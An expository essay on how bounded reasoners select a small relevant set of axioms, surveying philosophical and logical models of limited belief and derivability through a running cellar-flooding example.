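# Choosing which facts to reason from: how a limited reasoner can select a small relevant set of axioms

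## Why can a limited reasoner not use everything it knows?

Premise selection is the task of choosing, from everything a reasoner accepts, the few statements it will use to answer a particular question. Computer scientists also call it axiom selection or relevance filtering, and they study it because programs that search for proofs slow down badly when given too many statements. Philosophers and psychologists study the same task in people. Someone who wonders whether her cellar has flooded does not think about her cousins' birthdays. It is not obvious how she leaves them out, since she does not seem to consider and reject each one. She and the program are both bounded reasoners, meaning that they have limited time and memory and can take only so many steps of inference.

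A reasoner's knowledge base is all the sentences that it accepts and could reason from. An axiom is any sentence used as a starting point. Mathematicians often keep the word for basic laws, but here it also covers passing facts such as "it is raining". Symbols are the non-logical words in these sentences (names, predicates, functions, and letters that stand for whole sentences). An inference rule allows a step from sentences of one form to a sentence of another; the best known, modus ponens, leads from p and p→q ("if p then q") to q. A derivation is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A sentence is derivable from a set S if it is the last line of a derivation that uses only axioms in S. The goal is the sentence that the reasoner is trying to derive.

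Nine axioms about a wet Tuesday will serve as the running example. The goal is WetCellar, "the cellar is wet".

- A1: Rain→FullGutter
- A2: FullGutter→WetCellar
- A3: Rain
- A4: BurstPipe→WetCellar
- A5: BurstPipe
- A6: Rain→Umbrella
- A7: Umbrella→SlowWalk
- A8: Tuesday
- A9: Tuesday→Market

Modus ponens derives FullGutter from A3 and A1, then WetCellar from FullGutter and A2. A shorter derivation gets WetCellar directly from A5 and A4. A set of axioms is sufficient if the goal can be derived from it, and a sufficient set is minimal if removing any one member makes it insufficient. This knowledge base has exactly two minimal sufficient sets for WetCellar, {A1, A2, A3} and {A4, A5}. Of the 512 possible selections, 176 are sufficient because they contain one or both of these sets, but any other axioms they include are unnecessary for deriving the goal.

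A derivation is a finite list, so it can cite only finitely many axioms, even when the knowledge base is infinite. Any derivable goal therefore follows from some finite set of axioms, and removing unnecessary axioms one at a time leaves a minimal set. This shows that a minimal set exists, but not how to find it. Standard logic is also monotonic, meaning that adding axioms never removes a conclusion. In the example, whatever follows from {A4, A5} also follows from all nine axioms. A reasoner with unlimited time would therefore lose nothing by using everything it knows, so the reason to select axioms, at least in standard logic, is to reduce computation.

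### The cost of using everything

Provers usually rewrite their axioms as clauses, which are "or" statements. For example, A1 becomes "not Rain, or FullGutter". Suppose a program begins by trying every pair of clauses to see whether a rule applies. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n clauses, so the cellar example has 36. Modus ponens applies to four of them, yielding FullGutter, Umbrella, WetCellar and Market. Resolution, a more general rule that many provers use, can also join two conditionals end to end, and it yields a conclusion from six pairs.

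With three million clauses, the same first round has about 4.5 trillion pairs. At a million pairs a second, that round takes 52 days, and the next must also deal with whatever the first one produced. Real provers index their clauses so that they can skip pairs with no symbol to connect them. But an index removes only the pairs that cannot combine. Pairs that combine but produce nothing useful to the proof are as much of a problem, as when Rain and A6 lead to an umbrella and then to a slow walk.

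OpenCyc, the public part of a long-running project to write down common sense in logical form, held more than three million axioms around 2011. It was then the largest knowledge base available in first-order logic (the standard logic of names, predicates and words like "all" and "some"). A query usually needed no more than a few dozen of those axioms. *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey, 2016) describes how irrelevant axioms affect searches in the full system, Cyc, which had grown to 21.7 million assertions by then. In one example, a query asks which smaller events make up a birthday party. Cyc has a rule that simultaneous sub-events are sub-events, and another that draws conclusions about simultaneous sub-events from facts about the absorption of photons. Working backwards from the query through these two rules, the inference engine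 ends up reasoning about photon absorption, even though each step is formally correct.

Sharma and colleagues kept all the axioms available and trained the engine to try promising steps first, which cut inference time by about a factor of ten. So a reasoner can select axioms without deciding in advance which ones are permitted, because an axiom has no effect if time runs out before the reasoner tries a step that uses it.

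A limited reasoner cannot find the right small set of axioms by checking every subset, because n axioms have 2ⁿ subsets. That is 512 for nine axioms and a number with more than 900,000 digits for three million. Even if the reasoner knew that the answer needed exactly 24 of the three million axioms, it would have more than 10¹³¹ candidate sets to check. Selection is still worth attempting because many theorems in a large knowledge base can be proved from a subset of its axioms. Sutcliffe, Urban and Schulz (2007), in the workshop volume *Empirically Successful Automated Reasoning in Large Theories*, include this property in their description of a large theory, along with having many axioms and many predicates.

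Even checking beliefs for consistency can take more computation than a limited reasoner can do. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Cherniak (1988) considered the truth-table method, which goes through every combination of true and false for the propositions involved. He imagined a computer that checks one line of the table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Between the big bang and the present, it could check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines, but the table for 138 independent propositions has more than 3 × 10⁴¹. Modern solvers settle many practical problems with far more propositions because they rarely need the whole table, but nobody has found a method that is fast in every case.

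People face a different limit, the size of short-term memory. Cherniak estimates that a human mind stores about three million items, though he thinks this may be off by a couple of orders of magnitude. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) adopts a model from psychology in which long-term memory has no practical limit, but short-term memory holds about six meaningful units, and only beliefs in short-term memory can serve as premises. Cherniak's character Smith believes that a flame can ignite gasoline and that the match in his hand has a flame, yet he holds the match over a gasoline tank to see whether it is empty. On Cherniak's account, Smith has filed the first belief under means of ignition and the second under means of illumination. He needed light, so he searched the illumination file and did not consider the two beliefs together.

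### Logical omniscience

Much of philosophy has worked with a reasoner without these limits. Logical omniscience is the idealisation that a reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, a sentence follows from a set of sentences, roughly, if it is true in every case in which all members of the set are true. For first-order logic, this coincides with derivability in any of the usual systems of rules. Under this idealisation, someone who accepts the nine axioms already believes that the cellar is wet and that there is a market. She also believes that the cellar is wet or the moon is made of cheese, along with infinitely many other consequences.

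This clearly fails as a description of people, since Smith did not infer that he was in danger. A defender of the idealisation could answer that Smith did not, at that moment, really believe that his match had a flame. Cherniak replies that the same man shields his fingers from the tip and uses matches to light bonfires. To keep the idealisation, we would have to say that he changes his mind back and forth all day. The ordinary explanation is that he holds one stable belief and sometimes fails to recall it. That explanation seems right, and we can also use it to predict which connections a person is likely to miss.

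No computer fits the description either. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order sentence and every set of premises, whether the sentence follows from the premises. The perfect logician of philosophical theory would therefore need powers beyond those of any algorithm, and Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of this implication. A prover that searches long enough will find a derivation if there is one, but if there is none the search may never end, and there is no general way to tell which case applies.

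Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, also rejects omniscience as a demand that people *ought* to believe whatever follows from their beliefs, even if they often don't. He argues that logic concerns implication, whereas reasoning is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, which includes giving some up as well as adding others. Modus ponens has no exceptions as a principle about implication, but there is no matching rule that whoever believes p and "if p then q" should go on to believe q. If the owner of the cellar goes downstairs and finds the floor dry, she should not conclude that it is wet. She should give up at least one axiom on each of the two routes.

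Harman's other argument, which bears more directly on selection, is that there may be no point in adding even an unobjectionable consequence to one's beliefs. The mind is finite, and a person who stored as many consequences of her beliefs as she could would waste her time and have no room for anything else. Harman allows that we implicitly believe indefinitely many things, such as that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, because our explicit beliefs obviously imply them, but only explicit beliefs take up space. In his book *Change in View* (1986), he developed this argument into the principle of clutter avoidance, that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities".

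Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022), in *In Defense of Clutter*, criticise the principle in the sharper form that Jane Friedman gave it, on which you must not believe a proposition if settling the matter serves no interest of yours. Suppose you believe that it will rain and that, if it does, your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You have no interest in the umbrella, but someone on the bus mentions your neighbour's name and the question crosses your mind. Surely you may answer it. If there is a rule against clutter, they suggest, it governs which questions we take up, not whether we may believe the obvious answer once a question has come up. This is a good objection to Friedman's rule, but it gives little support to the idea that a reasoner should believe everything that follows from her beliefs. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues grant that deriving those consequences one by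 one could well be a waste of resources. Applying the rule to questions instead of beliefs also suits a bounded reasoner rather well, since her goal determines which axioms are worth retrieving.

In *Harman's hardness arguments*, Millgram (1991) is suspicious of arguments in Harman's book that infer that one method of revising beliefs is rational because the alternative is too hard. Nobody can draw every conclusion, but that does not show that any particular way of drawing fewer is a good one.

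By the ideal standard of rationality, no human being would have any beliefs, so Cherniak (1981) proposed a weaker one in *Minimal Rationality* and restated it in his later article on memory. To count as having beliefs, an agent must make some of the inferences from them that would help it choose its actions, and remove some of the inconsistencies that arise, but not necessarily all of either. An agent that brought beliefs to mind at random would act in ways unconnected with what it believed, and we would have no reason to credit it with beliefs. Cherniak therefore treats selecting better than chance as a condition of being an agent. He also notes that choosing what to think about is itself work. If every such choice required a further inquiry into what was worth inquiring into, nobody would ever begin. He suggests, plausibly, that natural selection has stopped this regress in humans by building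 us to undertake certain inquiries automatically, but that suggestion is of little use to a designer of theorem provers.

### What remains of the ideal

The ideal is still useful. People criticise one another for missing obvious consequences, and this criticism would be hard to understand if logic set no standard for reasoning. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, distinguishes two ways of fitting the standards together. On the weaker view, ideal and bounded rationality are different assessments, and the same piece of reasoning can fall short on one and pass on the other. On the stronger view, there is only one kind of rationality, and it takes our limits into account, just as nobody is obliged to lift a five-ton boulder. Thorstad leans towards the stronger view but does not insist on it. The weaker view is enough for the study of premise selection, which uses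 the ideal to judge selections. Whether WetCellar is derivable from all nine axioms does not depend on whether anyone has time to derive it. If it is derivable from all nine but not from the selected ones, the selection has missed something.

*Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (Hooker, 1994) applies a distinction from the theory of science to Cherniak's arguments. Some idealisations simplify only quantities, and so can be reversed, while others cannot. Omniscience seems to be partly of each kind. With more time and memory, a prover gets closer to finding everything derivable, so to that extent it can approach the ideal. But an omniscient reasoner never has to decide what to consider. Premise selection disappears at the ideal rather than becoming easier on the way there, so the ideal reasoner cannot serve as a model of how to do it well.

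A reasoner that works from part of what it knows therefore has to choose a set of axioms and say correctly what follows from it. These tasks are separate from each other and from explaining what makes a set right for the goal. Suppose the owner of the cellar picks {A6, A7, A8}. She can correctly report that WetCellar is not derivable from those three sentences, but she has still chosen the wrong ones. Or she may pick {A4, A5} by luck and derive the goal in one step, yet be unable to say why she should reason from those two rather than the other seven, which she accepts just as firmly.

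## How have logicians modelled a reasoner that uses only part of what it knows?

The standard logic of belief, which Jaakko Hintikka developed in the 1960s, describes a reasoner by the possible worlds it cannot rule out. The reasoner believes a sentence if it is true in all of those worlds. In the cellar example, a world makes each of the eight symbols true or false, so there are 256 worlds. Only one is compatible with the nine axioms the cellar's owner accepts, and every symbol is true in it. She therefore believes at once that the cellar is wet, that someone is walking slowly and that there is a market. This definition of belief makes her logically omniscient, so logicians who wanted to model a bounded reasoner had to change it.

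### Explicit and implicit belief

In an influential 1984 proposal, Hector Levesque divided belief into two kinds. A reasoner explicitly believes a sentence if it actively holds the sentence to be true, and implicitly believes whatever follows from its explicit beliefs. Levesque modelled explicit belief with situations, which are like worlds except that a sentence can be neither true nor false in a situation, or both. The reasoner explicitly believes p if p is true in every situation it considers possible. It implicitly believes p if p is true in every world that fits one of those situations.

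These clauses block modus ponens. A4 amounts to "not BurstPipe, or WetCellar". In a situation where BurstPipe is both true and false, A4 and A5 are both true even if WetCellar is not. An owner who considers such a situation possible can explicitly believe both axioms while believing only implicitly that the cellar is wet. This is the right result for a strange reason, since people who fail to connect two beliefs are not usually considering the idea that a pipe has both burst and not burst. The model also has no counterpart to attention. The owner explicitly believes all nine axioms together, along with every "or" sentence containing one of them, whatever else the sentence mentions.

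*Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini 2018) starts from the sentences a reasoner has stored. These sentences form the reasoner's belief base B, which need not include their consequences. The standard approach instead takes a reasoner's possible worlds as basic, and Lorini objects that this leaves unexplained where those worlds come from.

- The reasoner explicitly believes p if p ∈ B.
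- The reasoner implicitly believes p if p is true in every state that makes all of B true and agrees with the common ground, meaning the information that all the reasoners in the model take for granted.

Suppose there is no common ground and the owner's belief base is {A4, A5}. Both axioms are true in 64 of the 256 worlds, and WetCellar is true in all 64, so she implicitly believes it. The axioms in {A6, A7, A8} are also all true in 64 worlds, but WetCellar is true in only 32 of them. The belief base corresponds to a selected set, and the implicit beliefs are what an unlimited reasoner could derive from it. But both clauses describe a single moment, so they do not explain how the owner turns an implicit belief into an explicit one, or how her belief base came to contain only two of the nine axioms.

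### Awareness as a filter

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's 1988 paper *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* kept possible worlds and gave each reasoner an awareness set of sentences. A reasoner implicitly believes p if p is true in every world it considers possible, and explicitly believes p if p is also in its awareness set. *Logic of Awareness in Agent's Reasoning* (Kubono, Racharak and Tojo, 2023) describes the awareness set as the propositions to which a reasoner pays attention. In the general version of the logic, whoever builds the model can put any sentences in this set. Kubono and colleagues use a stricter version, in which a reasoner is aware of a sentence if it is aware of every symbol in it. Someone aware of BurstPipe and WetCellar is therefore aware of every sentence built from those two symbols, including sentences too long for them to read.

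Suppose that all nine axioms fix the worlds the owner considers possible, and that in the general version her awareness set contains only WetCellar. She then explicitly believes that the cellar is wet, although she is aware of no axiom that supports this. If we add A4 and A5 to her awareness set, she explicitly believes them too, but her belief about the cellar doesn't depend on them. If her awareness set instead contains A4 and A5 but not WetCellar, she explicitly believes both premises but not the conclusion, and the model has no reasoning step by which she could reach it. In each case the model starts from every consequence of all nine axioms and removes those outside her awareness set, so it filters conclusions rather than selecting axioms. It can describe what a person would report believing, but it doesn't explain how she could reason with less work.

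Kubono and colleagues make the related objection that facts outside the awareness set still narrow down the worlds a reasoner considers possible. They imagine two shop owners, one of whom knows of a cheap supply route that the other has never heard of. Because she knows about the route, the first owner can tell whether the second will expand. In Fagin and Halpern's logic, the second owner knows that the first can tell, though he has no idea how she could. Kubono and colleagues therefore add a rule that a reasoner cannot distinguish worlds that differ only in symbols it is unaware of. A reasoner then explicitly knows p only if it is aware of p and p is true in every world it can reach by moving repeatedly between indistinguishable worlds and worlds it considers possible.

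In the cellar example, suppose the owner is now aware only of WetCellar, and that she would not know whether the cellar was wet if the pipe were intact and the weather dry. She cannot distinguish the actual world from one in which the pipe is intact and the cellar is wet for some other reason. In that world she would consider it possible that the cellar is dry, so she does not explicitly know that it is wet. This is an improvement, because she no longer concludes that the cellar is wet from a burst pipe she is unaware of. However, the model still fixes in advance which symbols she is aware of, and she is still omniscient about sentences that contain only those symbols.

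### Retrieving and combining premises

Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini's *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents* describes a reasoner that forms beliefs by perceiving and inferring, and separates its explicit beliefs from its background knowledge. As in the standard logic, the reasoner has p in its background knowledge if p is true in every world it considers possible. For explicit beliefs, the model includes a list of sets of worlds, called neighbourhoods. The reasoner explicitly believes p if the set of its possible worlds where p is true is on the list. The list can contain the sets for A4 and A5 without containing the set for WetCellar, so the reasoner need not explicitly believe every consequence of its explicit beliefs.

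*Memory Management in Resource-Bounded Agents* (2019) adds time to a logic of this kind. It treats explicit beliefs as the contents of short-term memory, so attending to a fact amounts to holding it there, and background knowledge as what the reasoner can retrieve from long-term memory. Its inference rule lets the reasoner add χ to short-term memory if ψ is already there and ψ→χ is in its background knowledge, written K(ψ→χ), subject to conditions on time.

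Suppose the owner has the six conditional axioms in the background and nothing in short-term memory. She does not explicitly believe that the cellar is wet. Then she recalls a message from her plumber, which brings A5 into short-term memory. She forms the belief only when she retrieves A4 and combines it with A5 to infer WetCellar. Had she remembered only that it was Tuesday, she could have inferred that there was a market but not that the cellar was wet. Here she has to use suitable premises, whereas in the awareness model she needed only to be aware of the conclusion.

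The background knowledge still includes all of its logical consequences. A1 and A2 imply Rain→WetCellar, so that conditional is in the background too, and the owner can get from Rain to WetCellar in one step. The route through the gutter should take two applications of modus ponens, but in the model it takes no more steps than the route through the pipe. If all nine axioms are in the background, WetCellar is true in every world she considers possible, and so is Tuesday→WetCellar. She could then infer that her cellar is wet from the fact that it is Tuesday. The model correctly requires her to bring something to mind, but it treats much of the reasoning as already done in long-term memory, without counting the effort.

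### Inference that takes time

Active logic, which began as step logic in the 1980s, takes a stricter approach by counting every step of reasoning and making belief depend on time. In *Active Logics*, Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues contrast it with what they call static logics, whose theorems form a fixed set whether or not anyone has derived them. In active logic, the rules a reasoner can apply depend on its current beliefs, which are generally only some of the sentences it has proved so far. In the simplest case, if p and p→q are current beliefs at step i, then q becomes a belief at step i + 1.

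If all nine axioms are current at step 0, the owner believes FullGutter, WetCellar, Umbrella and Market at step 1. At step 2 she adds SlowWalk and derives WetCellar again, this time through FullGutter. Because the logic keeps track of time, it can represent a reasoner's thoughts about her own reasoning, such as that she has worked on a problem for fifteen minutes and should perhaps give up. It also allows beliefs to disappear. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues describe a woman who is buying paint for a barn while her friend fetches a ladder. She sees a sign that the shops on her friend's street are closed and concludes that it is too late to paint today. She abandons that conclusion when she later finds a message from her friend saying that the ladder is already in the barn.

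Counting steps does not limit how many inferences a reasoner makes at each step. With a large knowledge base, a reasoner that applied every rule it could would soon have far too many beliefs. Researchers on active logic have therefore also used a small short-term memory as a focus of attention, so that rules apply only to the sentences in it. Suppose the owner can focus on just two of her nine axioms. Only the pair {A4, A5} then yields WetCellar in one step. The logic correctly describes what she can derive from any pair, but its inference rule provides no basis for choosing one pair over another.

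### Bounding effort by belief levels

Lakemeyer, Levesque, Klassen, Schwering and others developed, over a series of papers, an approach that limits the depth of reasoning. It sorts beliefs into levels by how many case distinctions the reasoner must make. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (Chen, Saffidine and Schwering, 2018) analyses this approach and criticises earlier theories, including Levesque's and Fagin and Halpern's, for either limiting belief in too fine-grained a way or missing simple inferences.

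Level 0 relies on unit propagation, a rule that deletes from an "or" statement any alternative that contradicts a known fact. Given Rain, it reduces "not Rain, or FullGutter" to FullGutter. The reasoner believes an "or" statement at level 0 if repeated unit propagation from its knowledge base yields that statement or a stronger one. It believes p at level k + 1 if there is some question for which adding each possible answer to the knowledge base would make it believe p at level k. For example, suppose Sally's father is either Frank or Fred, and whichever is her father is rich. Unit propagation does not yield that Frank or Fred is rich. But each answer to the question "Who is Sally's father?" either yields that conclusion or contradicts the knowledge base, so the reasoner believes at level 1 that Frank or Fred is rich.

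In the cellar example, the owner believes WetCellar at level 0, because unit propagation derives it both through the pipe and by the longer route through the gutter. She needs a higher level only if she is uncertain. Suppose we replace A3 and A5 with the single axiom "Rain or BurstPipe". She now has to consider two cases. If it rained, the gutter is full and the cellar is wet. If it did not, the pipe has burst and the cellar is wet. So she believes WetCellar at level 1.

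The levels thus limit how much a reasoner can branch, but not how many axioms it uses, because its whole knowledge base is available at every level, including level 0. Chen and colleagues give a known bound on the running time, 2ᵏ(|KB| + |α|)ᵏ⁺³, where |KB| and |α| are the sizes of the knowledge base and the goal. For a fixed level k this is polynomial, which computer scientists usually count as tractable, but each extra level multiplies the bound by twice the combined size of the knowledge base and the goal. A reasoner with three million axioms would therefore still have a lot of computation to do, even at low levels.

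Chen and colleagues prove that deciding what a reasoner believes is PSPACE-complete when the level is part of the input, not fixed beforehand. Problems in this class are thought to be harder than ordinary propositional reasoning. Limiting the reasoner can make the problem harder because it has to find the right case distinctions when only a few are available. In one of their examples, two distinctions are enough to prove the goal if the reasoner first asks about f and then picks its next question according to the answer, but not if it asks those questions in the other order. So the reasoner still has a selection problem, because it must choose which questions to ask. Schwering found that low levels work well in Sudoku and Minesweeper, which is encouraging, but in these games nearly everything the player knows bears on the puzzle.

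### Several frames of mind

Fagin and Halpern's paper also contains a model of local reasoning without awareness sets. The reasoner has several frames of mind, each with its own set of possible worlds. It believes p if p is true in every world of at least one frame, and it implicitly believes p if p is true in every world common to all its frames. If the owner has A4 in one frame and A5 in another, she can believe both without believing that the cellar is wet. Cherniak's Smith, who holds a match over a gasoline tank, fits this pattern well. However, the reasoner still draws every possible conclusion within each frame, and the model does not represent which frame the reasoner is currently using.

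Philosophers call a similar idea fragmentation. David Lewis (1982) wrote that he once believed that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He proposed that his beliefs had been in separate fragments, which guided him on different occasions. Robert Stalnaker (1984) added that each of a person's actions can be rational if a coherent picture of the world guides it, even if no single picture guides them all.

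Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this into a theory of decision. They want to require people to respect obvious implications without requiring logical omniscience, and they show that a single set of degrees of belief cannot do this. If A₁ obviously implies A₂, a reasonable person should be at least as confident of A₂ as of A₁. But many proofs reach surprising conclusions by a chain of obvious steps. Someone who respected every step would have to be at least as confident of the conclusion as of the starting sentence, and so would respect the surprising implication too.

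One model of such a reasoner is an access table. Each row lists a condition in which a person might have to make a choice, and a probability function that represents the information available to her in that condition. For example, someone who can spell "dreamt" may still fail to think of an English word that ends in "mt". She has access to the spelling in the row where "dreamt" is on her mind, but not in the row where she is looking at the blank squares of a crossword. She chooses rationally if she maximises expected utility using the probabilities in the row for her current condition.

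Elga and Rayo also require some logical competence within each row. They call a sentence salient if the person is attending to it. For any salient sentences A and B, her probabilities must satisfy P(not A) = 1 − P(A) and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), and "A and B" must not be more probable than either A or B. Suppose BurstPipe, "not BurstPipe" and WetCellar are salient to the owner, and she is certain of A4 and A5. Then "not BurstPipe" has probability 0, and since A4 is equivalent to "not BurstPipe, or WetCellar", WetCellar must have probability 1 by the second equation. If WetCellar is not salient, she can satisfy these conditions without being certain of it. A competent person therefore respects each simple implication in at least one row, but there may be no single row in which she respects them all.

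Elga and Rayo acknowledge that they modelled this requirement on Haim Gaifman's work. In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Gaifman considered how someone could be uncertain whether a very large number is prime, or of any other arithmetical statement that the axioms already settle. He restricted probabilities to a finite local set of sentences and required them to be coherent only with respect to limited deductions within that set. For example, the owner's local set might include BurstPipe, A4, WetCellar and the combinations needed to relate them. If she gives BurstPipe a probability of 0.9 and A4 a probability of 0.95, she must give WetCellar a probability of at least 0.85. If she leaves A4 out, nothing in the set connects the pipe with the cellar, and she can give WetCellar any probability. The local set limits what she has to consider, but Gaifman's coherence conditions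 do not determine which sentences should be in it.

In a 2026 blog post, *Logical omniscience*, Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the fragmentation models he knows of do not explain why people can combine a few facts so much more easily than many. For example, a weak chess player might make a move that allows checkmate in two, even though he would already know every step in an explanation of the threat. According to Schwarz, people in such cases can typically put two or three of the relevant facts together and act on the result, but not seven or eight.

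The models can at least represent the pattern. If there are eight relevant facts, we can give the chess player a separate frame for every three of them, which makes 56 frames, and no frame for all eight. But this does not explain why he has frames for three facts and none for eight, or predict what he would do with four. Elga and Rayo's theory explains the pattern better, because in it a person can work through a problem by attending to different sentences one after another and keeping what she learns each time. Combining eight facts then takes more steps than combining three. But for simplicity they assume that she has a perfect memory, so she would eventually succeed if she carried on. The chess player may well lose track of the first fact by the time he reaches the sixth.

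Schwarz thinks people fail to use some of what they know because they have trouble retrieving it. A person may have stored the information she needs in a format that is hard to convert into one she can use, or in a badly indexed part of memory. He wants a model of such failures that doesn't depend on the details of how the mind stores information, but he isn't sure one exists. Some facts about what people overlook may have no simple description in terms of their beliefs.

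### Where the focus comes from

In nearly all these models, the model's builder chooses which facts the reasoner focuses on. The builder has to specify the belief base, the awareness set, the contents of short-term memory, the frames of mind or the local set of sentences before the model can determine what the reasoner believes. Models that use belief levels don't require this choice, but only because the reasoner still uses the whole knowledge base.

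*Epistemic Planning with Attention as a Bounded Resource* (Belardinelli and Rendsvig, 2021) represents a reasoner's attention as a number, and each question requires a certain amount of it. A reasoner that has enough attention for a question uses that amount and learns the answer. A reasoner that doesn't have enough uses up what it has left and does not get the answer. In the paper's example, a woman wants to know whether two theorems, p and q, are true. If she tries to prove both together, she runs out of attention and learns nothing, but if she proves p and then looks up the known result that p implies q, she learns both. No algorithm can determine, for every problem in the general framework, whether some sequence of questions leads to the reasoner's goal. An algorithm can do so if every non-trivial question uses some attention, because attention eventually runs out. However, the model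 assumes that searching for the right sequence uses no attention, although a bounded reasoner finds that search difficult.

Elga and Rayo treat attending to a sentence as an action, which is rational if it has the highest expected utility. In their example, Watson is offered a £5 bet that pays £100 if a long sentence about the weather is true. The sentence is a contradiction, because it implies that it is sunny, that it is windy, and that it is not both. Watson can't see this at a glance, but he can attend to the sentence one part at a time. At each point he could instead return to a part he has already analysed, or think about a happy childhood memory. He should attend to a new part if he thinks it is likely to teach him something and he cares enough about the money. By continuing to do this, he discovers the contradiction and declines the bet.

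Elga and Rayo acknowledge that this risks the regress Cherniak noted about choosing what to think about. They treat the rule as a standard by which a theorist judges Watson's choices from outside, so Watson doesn't have to calculate expected utilities himself. The owner of the cellar can meet the same standard by attending to A4 and A5, if she thinks they are likely to settle her question. But the theory takes that probability as given, and she would need a way to estimate it before considering either axiom.

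## How can a reasoner state that something follows from a chosen set of axioms?

The owner of the cellar can use A4 and A5 to conclude that her cellar is wet. She can also conclude that WetCellar is derivable from {A4, A5}, which is a different claim. She should assert WetCellar on this basis only if she accepts both axioms. The derivability claim is only about the sentences A4, A5 and WetCellar, so it is true whether or not a pipe has burst, and a neighbour who thinks the plumber is lying can agree with it. A reasoner that selects axioms needs derivability claims to compare selections or to record that a selection worked.

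She cannot use an ordinary conditional, such as "if A4 and A5, then WetCellar", to state that the conclusion follows from the axioms, because in standard logic a conditional is true whenever its conclusion is true. If all nine axioms are true, then so is "if A8 and A9, then WetCellar", although nobody can derive a wet cellar from the day of the week and the market. For a finite set of axioms, the goal is derivable exactly when the conditional from those axioms to the goal is provable by logic alone, so she would still need a way to state that something is provable. She also could not use a conditional to state that *some* pair of axioms is sufficient, because "if" joins sentences and does not range over sets of them.

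### Building the statement

To make a claim about a sentence, we need a name for it. Quotation marks provide one, as when we say that "BurstPipe" has nine letters. Kurt Gödel used numbers instead, so that statements about sentences became statements of arithmetic. Suppose we give BurstPipe the number 1, WetCellar the number 2 and the arrow the number 3. A4 is then the sequence 1, 3, 2. Using these numbers as exponents of the first three primes gives A4 the code 2¹ × 3³ × 5² = 1350, and factorising 1350 recovers the sequence. The code of A5 is 2 and that of WetCellar is 4. The same method gives a code to a list of sentences. The list A4, A5, WetCellar has the code 2¹³⁵⁰ × 3² × 5⁴, which has 411 digits.

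Other codings would also work. Saitou and Noguchi (2026) built one in the proof assistant Lean 4 and report, in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, that no coding is canonical and that each requires a lot of ad hoc combinatorics.

The reasoner also needs a way to refer to sets of axioms. She can list the members, as in {A4, A5}, or describe them, as in "the axioms that contain BurstPipe". In the cellar example both refer to the same set, but she has to look through the knowledge base to find that out.

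With these names she can define two relations:

- Proof(x, S, p) means that x is a derivation of p that uses only axioms in S.
- Der(S, p) means that there is some x such that Proof(x, S, p).

Der({A4, A5}, WetCellar) is true because of this list:

1. BurstPipe→WetCellar (a member of the set, A4)
2. BurstPipe (a member of the set, A5)
3. WetCellar (from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens)

Checking the list takes no ingenuity, because the reasoner only has to confirm that each line is in the set or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The Alignment Forum's explanatory page *standard provability predicate* notes that a computer can always check a proof if it can compute which sentences are axioms and which steps the rules allow. But if a reasoner describes S in a way that makes membership hard to determine, she may be unable to tell whether a list is a proof from S, even when every inference in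 it is plainly correct.

### Laws of derivability, with and without a limit

Any relation that deserves to be called derivability should obey at least three laws:

- Inclusion: if p is in S, then Der(S, p).
- Monotonicity: if Der(S, p) and every member of S is in T, then Der(T, p).
- Cut: if Der(S, q) and Der(S ∪ {q}, p), then Der(S, p).

Cut lets a reasoner use intermediate results. FullGutter is derivable from {A1, A3}, and so from {A1, A2, A3}. WetCellar is derivable once FullGutter is added to that set. So WetCellar is derivable from {A1, A2, A3} alone, by a proof that first derives FullGutter.

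Der puts no limit on the length of a proof, so it does little to describe what a bounded reasoner can do. Let Derₙ(S, p) mean that p has a proof from S of at most n lines. Then Der₃({A4, A5}, WetCellar) is true. The proof that uses the gutter needs five lines (three axioms, FullGutter and WetCellar), so Der₄({A1, A2, A3}, WetCellar) is false and Der₅({A1, A2, A3}, WetCellar) is true.

Inclusion and monotonicity still hold when the number of steps is limited, but cut requires a larger limit. If q has a proof of at most m steps from S, and p has one of at most n steps from S ∪ {q}, then we can conclude only Derₘ₊ₙ(S, p). In the gutter example m and n are both 3, which guarantees a proof of at most six lines. The actual proof has five because FullGutter need appear only once. The larger limit prevents logical omniscience from returning, since someone who can derive p within n steps, and "if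 p then q" within n steps, may need more than n steps to derive q.

By monotonicity, WetCellar also has a three-line proof from all nine axioms. Suppose a reasoner looks for it by trying every possible pair of opening lines. She has 81 pairs to try with nine axioms and four with {A4, A5}. In both cases two pairs lead to the goal, A4 followed by A5 and the reverse. The search is much easier with the smaller set, but Der₃ is true of both because n measures the length of a proof that exists, not the work of finding it.

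In the cellar example, modus ponens yields only parts of the axioms, so limiting the number of lines leaves finitely many lists to check. In first-order logic, a single line can be any length, so the limit must apply to the total number of symbols in the proof to guarantee a finite search.

### When no proof turns up

Once the owner has found a proof, she knows that Der(S, p) is true. She can also prove this claim formally by turning each step of her checking into a statement about the list. Logicians build this into their definitions. For example, Saitou and Noguchi count a formula as a provability predicate for a set of axioms T only if, whenever p is derivable from T, the formula "p is derivable from T" is provable in the theory used to reason about T.

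Because of Church's theorem, first-order logic has no general test of this kind for "not derivable from S." A reasoner can still establish some negative claims by describing a counterexample. For example, on a dry Tuesday when nobody carries an umbrella and the cellar is dry, A6, A7 and A8 are all true and WetCellar is false. The rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, so WetCellar is not derivable from {A6, A7, A8}. But some non-derivable goals of first-order logic have only infinite counterexamples, and no method finds a counterexample whenever one exists.

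When a reasoner has found neither a proof nor a counterexample, what she can report depends on how thoroughly she searched. If she has checked every possible proof of up to n steps, she may state that Derₙ(S, p) is false. If she skipped some of them, as practical provers usually do, she knows only that she found no proof.

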